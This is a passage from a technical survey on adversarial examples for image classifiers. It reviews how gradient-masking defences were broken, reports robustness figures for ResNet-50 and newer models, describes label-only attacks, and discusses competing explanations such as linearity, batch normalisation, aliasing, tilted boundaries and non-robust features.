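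One of the broken defences protected ImageNet classifiers against l2 attacks by processing each image before classifying it, such as by compressing it as a JPEG or rebuilding it from patches of clean photographs. Its designers reported that the best versions kept over 60% accuracy. Such processing blocks gradient attacks because it involves rounding or selection, which have no useful derivative. Athalye and colleagues ran the real operation when computing the network's output, but computed the gradient as if the operation had changed nothing. This approximation is reasonable because the processed image is supposed to look like the original. With a root-mean-square change of 0.005 per colour value, or about 1.3 grey levels, their attack reduced accuracy to 0% and could force any chosen label.

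Another ImageNet defence randomly resized each image and randomly padded it with zeros, so the gradient for one random draw poorly approximated the gradient for the next. Accuracy was 32.8% under the designers' strongest attack, and they dismissed an attack over many more draws as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.0% at an l-infinity budget of 0.031 by averaging the gradient over random draws at each step.

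The two defences that did not rely on masking both used adversarial training. The better known one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 0.031.

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a defence is masking its gradients:

- One large gradient step fools the network more often than many small ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, although a white-box attacker has strictly more information.
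- An attacker with an unlimited budget still fails on some images. With no limit, the attacker could replace the photograph altogether, so accuracy should reach 0%.
- Random sampling inside the ball finds errors that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not produce more errors.

Researchers then began to treat the absence of these five signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that it isn't proof, because the signs don't cover every kind of masking. They focus mainly on defences that inject random noise into the network.

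A careful evaluation today therefore states the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows, runs AutoAttack, and checks for the five signs. It also includes an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works. The variety of the attacks matters as much as their strength. Pintor and colleagues point out that most published attacks are small variations on one technique and tend to fail together.

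### The curve for a standard ResNet-50

MadryLab, which developed the robustness software library, publishes accuracies for a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 and for one adversarially trained with an l2 budget of 3. The figures below are for 100-step PGD.

| l2 budget ε | Grey levels per value | Standard ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 trained at ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 76.13% | 57.90% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 2.98% | 54.42% |
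| 1 | 0.66 | 0.37% | 50.67% |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.14% | 43.02% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.12% | 35.09% |

At a budget of 0.5, the standard network still correctly classifies only about 4% of the images it got right before the attack, and at a budget of 1, about 0.5%. Its accuracy falls towards zero with each increase in budget, as it should if the gradients are informative. Using 100 attack steps instead of 20 changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point at every budget.

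The standard network is more accurate at ε = 0 and far less accurate at 0.5, so the two accuracy curves cross in between. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured distances that help locate the crossing. Their median for a standard ResNet-50 was 0.09, so accuracy at that budget is about 50% if the median includes images that the network gets wrong without any attack, and about 38% if it doesn't.

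The medians that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 probably include images that the network misclassified before any attack. Those medians run from 0.80 to 1.36. For the network from the same library trained at ε = 3, half of all images are misclassified by a budget of about 1.1, but more than half of the images it classified correctly at first are still classified correctly at a budget of 3. Whether or not the medians include the initial errors, the standard network has already fallen behind at a budget of 0.09, which changes each pixel value by less than a tenth of a grey level on average. The adversarially trained network still has over 54% accuracy under PGD at more than five times that budget.

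MadryLab's standard ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, kept 7.34% accuracy at an l2 budget of 0.25, or about 1.2 grey levels per value. The ImageNet network has lower accuracy even at about a third of a grey level per value.

### Whether newer standard models are less brittle

Many classifiers developed since ResNet-50 (2015) are vision transformers (ViTs), which split the image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. Others, such as ConvNeXt, are updated convolutional networks. Training has also changed. CLIP, for example, learns from images paired with captions and labels an image by finding the description that fits it best. These newer models are more accurate on ordinary photographs, but the evidence on their robustness to small l2 perturbations is mixed.

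*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) provides the closest comparison. It reports attacks using 40 steps of PGD at an l2 budget of 0.5 on networks trained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. The DINO ResNet kept 0.67% accuracy and the DINO vision transformer 22.58%. The ResNet's result is close to MadryLab's 2.98% for the ordinary ResNet-50, so the two tests seem to use the same pixel scale. The transformer did much better but still mislabeled more than three-quarters of the images after an imperceptible change.

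Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, also found a transformer somewhat harder to fool. They limited the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all the colour values, to 20. Three gradient attacks succeeded on 86 to 90% of the images that a standard ResNet-50 had classified correctly, and on 64 to 76% for the transformer ViT-B/16. An l1 budget has no fixed equivalent in l2, because the l2 norm depends on how the change is distributed. Changing 20 values from zero to full brightness gives an l2 norm of 4.5, while spreading the same total change evenly over the whole image gives about 0.05.

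Part of the transformer's lead in that test came from weak attacks. When Shirian and colleagues also limited one of their attacks, a version of APGD, to changing each value by at most 4/255, its success rate on the transformer rose from 63.5% to 67.25%. The extra limit only shrinks the set of allowed perturbations, so it could not have improved a perfect attack. The original attack must have missed perturbations that would have succeeded.

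CLIP shows no sign of robustness at the budgets tested so far. In *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026), CLIP without any defence averages 61.4% accuracy on eight image datasets other than ImageNet, but scores 0.0% on every one under 100 steps of PGD at an l-infinity budget of 4/255. In *AGC* (2026), PGD lowers the average accuracy of a CLIP model built on a ResNet-50 from 53.2% to 0.4% on another group of eight datasets, at a budget given as ε = 1.0. The first attack is much larger than the l2 changes discussed above, since changing every value by 4/255 gives an l2 norm of about 6. These results show that training on captioned web images doesn't make a model robust, but they don't show whether CLIP would beat ResNet-50 at an l2 budget of 0.5.

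More training data also helps only some designs. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, pre-training on ImageNet-21K, the full 21,000-class collection, helped the plain ViT but hurt Swin, a transformer that processes the image in local windows.

Other tests give a more hopeful picture because they don't measure accuracy under a fixed l2 budget. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 models, including ConvNeXt and CLIP, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks included coloured geometric masks laid over the photograph, pasted-in objects, noise, blur, and artistic renderings of the same objects. None of them used gradients, and the changes had no size limit. The attacks' average success rate fell by about 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training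 data, which implies a drop from about 36% to 23% between the smallest dataset and the largest.

Model size mattered more than the amount of training data, with the failure rate falling 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in size. Larger models also tended to be trained on more data, so the simple trend with data includes some of the effect of size. The best model, the largest version of DINOv2, failed on 10.3% of the images it had first classified correctly.

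Resistance to masks and noise is a poor predictor of resistance to a gradient attack. The 2023 benchmark of 55 classifiers scored models on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added corruptions such as blur, noise and weather effects. A standard ResNet-50 scored 23.3, and one adversarially trained at an l-infinity budget of 4/255 scored 15.3, where higher is better. The order reverses under PGD at the same budget, where MadryLab's standard ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 0.03% and its adversarially trained one has an accuracy of 33.38%.

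Averaging accuracy over many attacks hides the difference between weak and strong ones. Çağatan and colleagues report that an ordinary supervised ResNet-50 averages 34.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 76.1% on clean images. The average is this high partly because it includes single-step attacks and universal perturbations (one pattern added to every image), which are much weaker than a search tailored to each image.

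### Attacks that see only the label

Everything so far in this section, apart from Square Attack and the masks and corruptions, needs the network's gradients. An attacker who can only submit images and see the predicted label can still find small l2 perturbations, but needs many more queries.

The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the network already mislabels, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original photograph. Each round takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the photograph the same, then a short step straight towards it. If the network still mislabels the result, the attack keeps the new image. Otherwise it returns to the previous image and tries another direction. The attack soon reaches the border of the region where the network gives the right label, then follows the outside of that border to images closer to the photograph. It shortens its steps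 when too many of them fail.

HopSkipJump makes better use of each query. It first finds a point on the border by binary search along the line between a mislabelled image and the photograph. It then adds many small random perturbations at that point, flips the sign of those that don't produce a wrong label, and averages them all to estimate the direction perpendicular to the border. The attack steps in that direction, further into the mislabelled region, then uses binary search back towards the photograph to find a closer point on the border.

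A simple calculation shows why this takes so many queries. Near a flat border in d dimensions, the cosine between the true direction and an estimate from B random perturbations is about

1 / √(1 + πd / 2B).

For a ResNet-50 input, with d = 150,528, a thousand queries give a cosine of 0.06 between the estimated and exact directions, and ten thousand give 0.2. Reaching 0.7, an angle of 45 degrees, takes about 236,000 queries at a single point. A white-box attacker gets the exact direction from one backward pass. HopSkipJump works because it can make some progress with even a poor estimate, and it repeats the estimate at points closer and closer to the original image.

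Given enough queries, both attacks can find perturbations nearly as small as those found by gradient attacks, but researchers usually compare label-only attacks under a query limit. *Lp-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack* (2024), for example, allows 10,000 queries per image for targeted attacks on ImageNet. At limits of this order, the attacker is usually still far from the minimum distance. Even Square Attack, which uses the model's scores as well as the label, left the adversarially trained ResNet-50 with 46.6% accuracy after 5,000 queries with an l2 budget of 3, while the gradient attacks in AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to about 28%.

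Label-only attacks raise the same doubt about the robustness of transformers as the l1 tests did. In *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (2024), attacks designed for convolutional networks fooled ResNet-50 with smaller l2 changes than they needed to fool vision transformers on ImageNet. An attack designed for transformers fooled every transformer tested with much smaller average changes, so some of their apparent robustness came from the choice of attack.

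## How a small change grows through a ResNet

The median perturbation that fools a standard ResNet-50 has an l2 norm of only 0.09. It works because its many tiny components all change the logits in the same direction, and because the logits change very quickly along the perturbation. The first effect is simple addition, but why the logits change so quickly is much less settled.

### Many tiny changes that push the same way

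Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as rare, but spread so finely through the space of images that one lies close to almost every photograph, much as some rational number lies close to every real number. Early explanations therefore blamed the nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that even a linear model will have adversarial examples if its inputs have enough dimensions.

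Suppose a model scores an image x by the weighted sum w·x of its n colour values. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. If an attacker changes every value by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by εmn, where m is the average absolute weight. The change in the score therefore grows with n, even though each value still changes by only ε. Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers favour nearly linear parts because they are easier to train. One such part is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

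With an l2 budget, the largest possible change in the score is ε‖w‖, which does not include the number of values. A larger image makes an l2 attack of a given norm stronger only if the gradient is also larger.

For a network, w is the gradient of the logit gap, and the distance to a flat border is the gap divided by ‖w‖. An image with a gap of 4 and a distance of 0.09 has a gradient norm of about 44, which is a root-mean-square gradient of about 0.11 across the image's 150,528 values. If the network were linear, changing one typical value from black to white would change the gap by only about 0.11. The adversarial perturbation changes each value by about 0.00023 and reduces the gap by about 0.000027 per value. These contributions all have the same sign, so they add up to 4.

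### Why random noise does so little

In a random perturbation, the contributions have mixed signs and mostly cancel. The cosine between a random direction and w is typically about 1/√d, or 1/388 for a ResNet-50 input. In a linear model, a random perturbation must therefore be about 388 times as long as the adversarial one to have the same effect. For the median adversarial distance of 0.09, the random perturbation would need a length of 35, or 23 grey levels per value, which looks like heavy grain.

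Real networks do tolerate noise on this scale. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) added Gaussian noise to ImageNet photographs. If the inputs were scaled in the usual way, the noise was about 29 grey levels per value, with an l2 norm of about 44. It lowered the top-five accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet from 88.7% to 79.6%. This is only a rough check on the figure of 35, because the network is smaller than ResNet-50 and top-five accuracy is a looser measure than whether the top label is correct. But accuracy fell by only nine percentage points even though the noise was nearly 500 times as long as the median adversarial perturbation for ResNet-50.

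Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the argument to networks with curved borders. They also considered attackers between the two extremes, who can search freely within a random subspace of m dimensions. If the border is flat enough, the smallest perturbation in that subspace is about √(d/m) times as long as the smallest one overall. Setting m = 1 gives the ratio of √d for a single random direction. They tested the formula on two ImageNet networks without skip connections, VGG-F and VGG-19, using 1,000 images each. When m is one hundredth of d, the formula predicts perturbations ten times as long, and the measured lengths were on average 1.04 times the prediction.

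There is less evidence for a single random direction. Fawzi and colleagues show one photograph, a cauliflower that VGG-F labels an artichoke after clearly visible noise is added. Their theorem doesn't help here, because its flatness condition becomes stricter as m shrinks. For m = 1 and a distance of 0.09, the border's radius of curvature would have to exceed 67,000, while the two most distant images possible are only 388 apart. For m = d/100, a radius of about 45 is enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the √d rule may hold even when the border is far from meeting it. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derives the same scaling for linear classifiers with random weights, and reports that bounds of this kind accurately predict the noise tolerance of deep image classifiers.

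The subspace result also means that a perturbation can be mostly random and still fool the network. If the formula holds for ResNet-50, an attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a norm of about 0.9, or only 0.6 of a grey level per value. Fawzi and colleagues fooled a network with an invisible pattern made entirely of copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016".

Cancellation also explains why adding a little noise during training is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits, randomly adding or subtracting 0.25 at every pixel. The network misclassified 86.2% of images made by the sign method with the same l-infinity limit, hardly better than the 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

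### Multiplying the layers' worst cases

A network's steepness must come from its layers. Szegedy and colleagues measured the most that each layer of AlexNet can enlarge a change. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, this limit is the matrix's largest singular value, written ‖W‖. ReLU and max-pooling, which keeps the largest number in each small patch, cannot enlarge a change. The limit for the whole network, called a Lipschitz constant, is therefore at most the product of the layers' limits.

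For AlexNet's eight layers, the limits were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4, and their product is about 790,000. If an image has a logit gap of 4, this bound guarantees its label only up to an l2 distance of about 0.0000036. *Parseval Networks* (2017) notes that the bound can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Fifty layers with a limit of only 1.3 each would give a product of about 500,000.

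A perturbation reaches this limit only if each layer passes it on in exactly the direction the next layer stretches most. Szegedy and colleagues warned that large bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist, although small bounds would rule them out.

Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether large layer norms cause brittleness. They trained convolutional networks with three methods that shrink these norms. Accuracy on ordinary images improved, but robustness fell slightly. They also found that networks made robust by adversarial training had norms as large as those of standard networks, or larger. A robust network can have large norms because a layer can stretch directions that the next layer ignores, which raises the layer's norm but hardly changes the network's output. A network can also be steep in parts of image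 space far from any photograph and still be flat around photographs. Layer norms are therefore a poor explanation of brittleness, which depends on the gradient near actual images.

### What each part of a ResNet contributes

A ResNet-50 combines convolutions and ReLUs with skip connections, batch normalisation and downsampling. The best way to test whether one of these makes the network brittle is to train networks with and without it. Galloway and colleagues did this for batch normalisation. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, and Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, did it for downsampling. All the networks in the table were trained without adversarial examples.

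| Change to the network | Dataset and network | Attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation removed | SVHN, VGG8 | PGD, l2, ε = 1.66 | 94.46% → 92.60% | 1.6% → 22.0% |
| Batch normalisation removed | CIFAR-10, VGG8 | PGD, l-infinity, ε = 0.03 | 88.7% → 87.9% | 35.7% → 52.9% |
| Most batch normalisation removed | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | PGD, l2, ε = 1.66 | 95.9% → 94.6% | 8.3% → 9.4% |
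| Alias-free downsampling | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | APGD | 93.03% → 93.12% | 72.49% → 75.06% |
| Alias-free downsampling | CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | APGD | 92.91% → 93.19% | 68.75% → 67.98% |
| Less aliasing in every layer | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | PGD, l2, "ε = 2" | 93.63% → 87.44% | 8.88% → 67.38% |
| Less aliasing in every layer | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | PGD, l2, "ε = 2" | 66.61% → 48.53% | 16.85% → 36.67% |

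SVHN contains photos of house numbers, and Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 64-by-64-pixel images. The budgets in the first three rows apply to normalised inputs. For CIFAR-10, a budget of 1.66 is about 0.4 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

**Batch normalisation** subtracts the average from each channel in the network, divides by the standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. These values are fixed in a trained network, so the layer enlarges a perturbation wherever the learned scale is larger than the standard deviation. Removing batch normalisation made VGG8, a small network without skip connections, much less brittle, which is causal evidence that it contributes to that network's brittleness. Galloway and colleagues also tested VGG8 on CIFAR-10 with an l2 attack and report accuracies of 59.7% and 65.6%. The l2 attack must have missed many errors, because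 its budget allowed every change available to the l-infinity attack in the table, which caused more errors.

On ImageNet, Galloway and colleagues compared pretrained VGG networks with and without batch normalisation. Under PGD with an l-infinity budget of about 0.6 of a grey level, the networks with batch normalisation had top-one accuracy 2.4 to 4.2 points lower and top-five accuracy 8.5 to 11 points lower. In the wide residual network, the closest of these to ResNet-50, removing most of the batch normalisation raised accuracy under the l2 attack by only about one point. So batch normalisation makes brittleness worse, but a ResNet would still be brittle without it.

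A **skip connection** adds a residual block's input x to the output of the block's layers, so a perturbation δ of x leaves the block as δ plus the change it causes in the layers' output. If that change is half as long as δ and points the same way, the block makes the perturbation 1.5 times as long, and sixteen such blocks in a row make it about 660 times as long. But the change may also point the other way and cancel part of δ.

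The evidence on how skip connections affect robustness is mixed and doesn't establish causation. Galloway and colleagues found their residual networks less robust than VGG on CIFAR-10, and said that future work should isolate the effect of the skips. In their ImageNet test, though, ResNet-18 did better than every VGG with batch normalisation. *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that adding skips to a different kind of network, which refines its features iteratively, made it more robust. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) shows that attacks on ResNet-like models fool other networks more often when they use more of the gradient that flows through the skips, but this doesn't show that a ResNet would be more robust without them.

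**Downsampling** shrinks the arrays inside the network, often by keeping only every second row and column. Suppose a perturbation makes the even columns slightly brighter and the odd columns slightly darker. A person sees no difference, because neighbouring changes cancel out. If the network then keeps only the even columns, the perturbation becomes a uniform brightening. This change from fine detail to a coarse signal is called aliasing. Blurring the array before dropping columns would prevent it. *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2021) found that a convolutional network could in principle learn to blur this way, but that a trained image classifier did not stop aliasing in its intermediate layers.

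Grabinski and colleagues replaced the downsampling with a version that removes all aliasing. Accuracy under attack rose by about 2.6 points in one 18-layer network and fell slightly in another. Aliasing from dropped rows and columns therefore seems to be a minor cause, at least on CIFAR-10 and under a mild attack that left the standard networks about 70% accurate.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba report far larger gains, but they changed more of the network. The **ReLU** also creates fine detail, because it cuts a smooth signal off sharply at zero. They blurred its output and shifted its input so that at least 60% of the values in each channel pass through. On ResNet-50, blurring without this shift gave much less robustness. The experiment shows that the changes together caused the gains, but it can't separate the effect of aliasing from the other effects of changing the activation function.

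Their test was also fairly weak, using only single-step attacks and 20-step PGD. They argue that their network can't be masking its gradients because every part of it is differentiable, but defensively distilled networks were differentiable too and still masked their gradients. Their "ε = 2" is probably not on the usual scale, since MadryLab's standard CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 kept only 7.34% accuracy at an l2 budget of 0.25. Their changes also lowered clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by 18 points, so it is doubtful that they would suit full-size photographs.

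### Gradient size and image size

*Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites a line of research showing that networks with random weights have adversarial examples even before training. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, trace this to how designers choose the starting weights.

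To keep signals about the same size from layer to layer, designers draw each weight at random with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs. A neuron that reads d colour values has weights of about 1/√d each, so its gradient has an l2 norm of about 1 regardless of image size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the gradient norm is also independent of image size in networks of many layers. But changing every value by one grey level gives a perturbation whose l2 norm grows as √d, so the damage from a perturbation of fixed visibility also grows as √d. Goodfellow and colleagues' formula, εmn, would grow in proportion to the number of inputs n if the average weight m were constant, but m shrinks as 1/√n.

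The distances measured by SuperDeepFool fit this pattern. The median distance was 0.10 for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, even though the ImageNet input has 49 times as many values. The two datasets differ in many other ways, so the match may be partly coincidence.

The proof assumes that weights are independent and average zero, and that each ReLU blocks half its inputs whatever the weights are. These conditions hold well at the start of training but fail afterwards, and the theorem does not cover residual networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore tested its prediction by experiment. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 by 256 pixels by copying pixels, and trained a convolutional network at each size. Clean accuracy stayed the same, while vulnerability to a fixed change per pixel grew roughly as √d. They found a similar dependence on image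 size in a 12-class subset of ImageNet shrunk to several sizes.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, had already disputed any such link. They argue that a larger image increases both the effect of the perturbation and w·x, the score that the perturbation has to overcome. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side and trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s. The l2 norm needed to fool it on 99% of digits rose from 4.6 to 31, nearly in proportion to the side length, so the perturbations were no harder to see than before.

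Galloway and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with networks. They suspected that batch normalisation had distorted Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments, so they trained MNIST classifiers without it, adding weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Enlarging the digits from 28 to as much as 112 pixels a side left a linear model's accuracy under attack within about 4% of its original value. Without weight decay, a small network's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 47.6% as the digits grew from 28 to 84 pixels, at an l-infinity budget of 0.1. With weight decay, its accuracy was 87.9% at both 56 and 84 pixels.

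These results are compatible. A classifier can handle enlarged images by averaging each block of copied pixels, which spreads its gradient over more values. If the sides become k times as long, the gradient's l2 norm falls to 1/k and the distance to the border grows k times. High dimension doesn't prevent this, but ordinary starting weights don't produce it and ordinary training doesn't reliably lead to it. Tanay and Griffin's linear model did learn to average this way, as did Galloway and colleagues' regularised models, on a much easier task than ImageNet.

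Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that continuing to train after the loss had reached its minimum slightly improved accuracy but badly damaged robustness. During that training, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images.

### How far the linear picture holds

All of this treats the network as if it were linear between the photograph and the adversarial example. A more exact estimate of the loss adds a term for curvature:

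L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes from place to place. The linear account works as long as the last term stays small.

Some evidence suggests that networks respond almost linearly to small changes in the input. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many CIFAR-10 networks with different methods and attacked them with changes of up to 1.3 grey levels. The average gradient norm predicted almost exactly how often PGD would succeed, whatever the training method. Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices through the class borders of three networks, and the borders looked nearly flat except where several classes met.

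The ResNet-50 distances fit the linear account less well. In an exactly linear network, DeepFool would find the shortest perturbation in one step. On the standard ResNet-50, its median perturbation was more than three times as long as SuperDeepFool's. So even this close to the photograph, the gradient changes direction enough to make DeepFool's perturbations much longer than necessary.

A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, and its output is exactly linear as long as no ReLU switches on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version lie in different pieces, and that the sign method's direction crosses more pieces than a random direction does. The authors conclude that this falsifies the linear explanation. The result does rule out the strictest form of that explanation, in which a single piece contains both images. But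 the gradient may change very little from one piece to the next, and small changes would then still add up along a path through many pieces.

### The tilted boundary

Tanay and Griffin's main objection is that being linear doesn't make a classifier fragile. They made two classes of images whose left half is random noise and whose right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half, so an attacker had to turn the right half grey to change its answer, and a person would then be unsure of the class too. On MNIST, the perturbations that fooled linear models were easy to see and looked roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas those that fool deep networks on ImageNet are invisible and look like noise.

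One proposed explanation for this brittleness is the angle of the classifier's decision boundary. Photographs vary a lot in some directions of image space and hardly at all in others. For example, natural images contain little very fine, pixel-by-pixel detail. A classifier can tilt its boundary far along a direction in which the images barely vary, and almost every image will stay on the same side. But the tilted boundary runs close to all of them, so a small step in that direction crosses it.

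Suppose the images have a variance of 1 along a useful direction and one millionth along an unused one. Tanay and Griffin calculate that tilting the border from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of images. But the distance from an image to the border shrinks to about a sixth, because it is proportional to the cosine of the tilt. Tilting adds a large component to w along the unused direction, where the training images vary so little that the gap on ordinary images stays almost the same while ‖w‖ grows. This offers a reason for the steep gradients that Goodfellow and colleagues assume.

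If the explanation is right, penalising large weights should straighten the border. Tanay and Griffin found this in linear classifiers, where strong regularisation moved the border towards the midpoint between the class averages. Szegedy and colleagues' earlier results for linear models on MNIST are consistent with this. Raising the weight penalty from 0.0001 to 0.01 and then to 1 increased the average distortion needed to cause a misclassification from 0.062 to 0.10 and then 0.14 per pixel, but it also increased test error from 7.4% to 9.4% and then 20%.

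The evidence for deep networks is indirect. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt, but this is weak evidence that tilt causes the vulnerability. Ordinary regularisation has certainly not been enough, since He and colleagues trained their ResNets with weight decay. Tanay and Griffin also accept that some tilting is useful, because a direction in which images vary very little may still help to distinguish the classes. In that case, a penalty strong enough to remove all the tilt would reduce accuracy.

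## Patterns that predict the label but are easily reversed

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that ordinary image datasets contain many faint patterns that help predict the label, and that networks are fragile because they rely on these patterns. Training rewards only accuracy, so a pattern too faint to see can get as much weight as a tail or a pair of ears if it predicts the label equally well. An attacker can reverse the faint pattern with a change that nobody notices.

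If this is right, a fragile network uses patterns that predict the labels of new photographs that nobody has tampered with, so its fragility isn't simply a mistake that more data or less overfitting would correct.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues give their definitions for the two-class case, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that maps an image to a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset.

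- A feature is **useful** if the average of y·f(x) is at least some positive number ρ, so that its sign tends to agree with the label.
- It is **robust** if the average stays above zero when an attacker changes every image, within the budget, to make y·f(x + δ) as low as possible.
- It is **useful but non-robust** if it predicts the label on unmodified images but the attacker can push that average below zero. The feature then points to the wrong class.

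For a linear feature with weights w, an attacker with an l2 budget of ε can lower y·f(x) by ε‖w‖, which reduces its average from ρ to ρ − ε‖w‖. If ρ is 0.3 and ‖w‖ is 2, the average falls to 0.1 at a budget of 0.1 and to −0.2 at a budget of 0.25, so the feature is robust at the smaller budget and non-robust at the larger one.

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse two Gaussian classes with opposite means and the same covariance. When the directions vary independently, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its class mean divided by its variance. For example, if the means are ±1 along one direction, with a variance of 1, and ±0.02 along another, with a variance of 0.0001, the weights are 1 and 200. Using both directions gives 98.7% accuracy, compared with 84% for the first alone. But the mean image of the positive class has a score of 1 + 200 × 0.02 = 5, and the gradient norm is about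 200, so the decision boundary is about 0.025 away, compared with 1 for the first direction alone.

This is the tilted boundary of Tanay and Griffin, but here the tilt is not overfitting. It belongs to the most accurate classifier possible.

### Keeping only the robust features

To test the idea on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues tried to build a training set in which only robust features predict the label. For CIFAR-10 they proceeded as follows:

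1. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 with an l2 budget of 0.5 and treated the inputs to its final layer as the robust features.
2. For each training image x, they took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps, until the robust network's features for it nearly matched those for x.
3. They gave the result x's label. Anything else in the picture came from the random starting image, so it should not help to predict that label.
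4. They trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images.

As a control, they repeated the procedure with the features of a standard network.

| Training (CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy | l2, ε = 0.25 | l2, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Standard, images with robust features | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
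| Standard, images with a standard network's features | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The new network became far more robust although it never saw an adversarial example. The control network did not gain this robustness, so rebuilding the images is not enough to produce it. Since the architecture and training method were ordinary, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, treat the result as a counterexample to any claim that batch normalisation or residual networks lead to fragility on every dataset. Batch normalisation may still increase fragility on the usual datasets.

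Ilyas and colleagues tested robustness with up to 2,500 steps of PGD. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built similar datasets and ran AutoAttack, which left 18.93% accuracy at an l2 budget of 0.5. So the gain is real, but most of the adversarially trained network's robustness did not carry over, partly because the rebuilt images differ from ordinary photographs. At a budget of 0.25, the new network kept about 62% accuracy on rebuilt test images and 48% on the originals.

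Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups 203 ImageNet classes into nine broader ones, such as "dog", "bird" and "insect". They reported those results only in a chart. They did not use the full 1,000 classes because adversarial training on them was difficult and required a lot of computation.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are enough to train a classifier. For each training image, they chose a wrong class, either at random or by always taking the next class in the list. They then used 100 steps of PGD to make a standard network assign the image to that class, and relabelled the image to match. They limited the l2 norm of the perturbation to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet, or roughly two grey levels per pixel value in both cases.

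To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled. In the CIFAR-10 version with shifted labels, every picture labelled "cat" shows a bird and every picture labelled "deer" shows a cat. Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on these sets and tested them on unmodified, correctly labelled photographs.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
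| Perturbed, random new label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the shifted version, a network that had learned only the visible content of its training images would call a real cat a deer and get almost every test image wrong. The new network instead scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%. It gave the shifted label, the one it would have learned from the visible content, for only 16.2% of test images. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in unmodified photographs of the target class.

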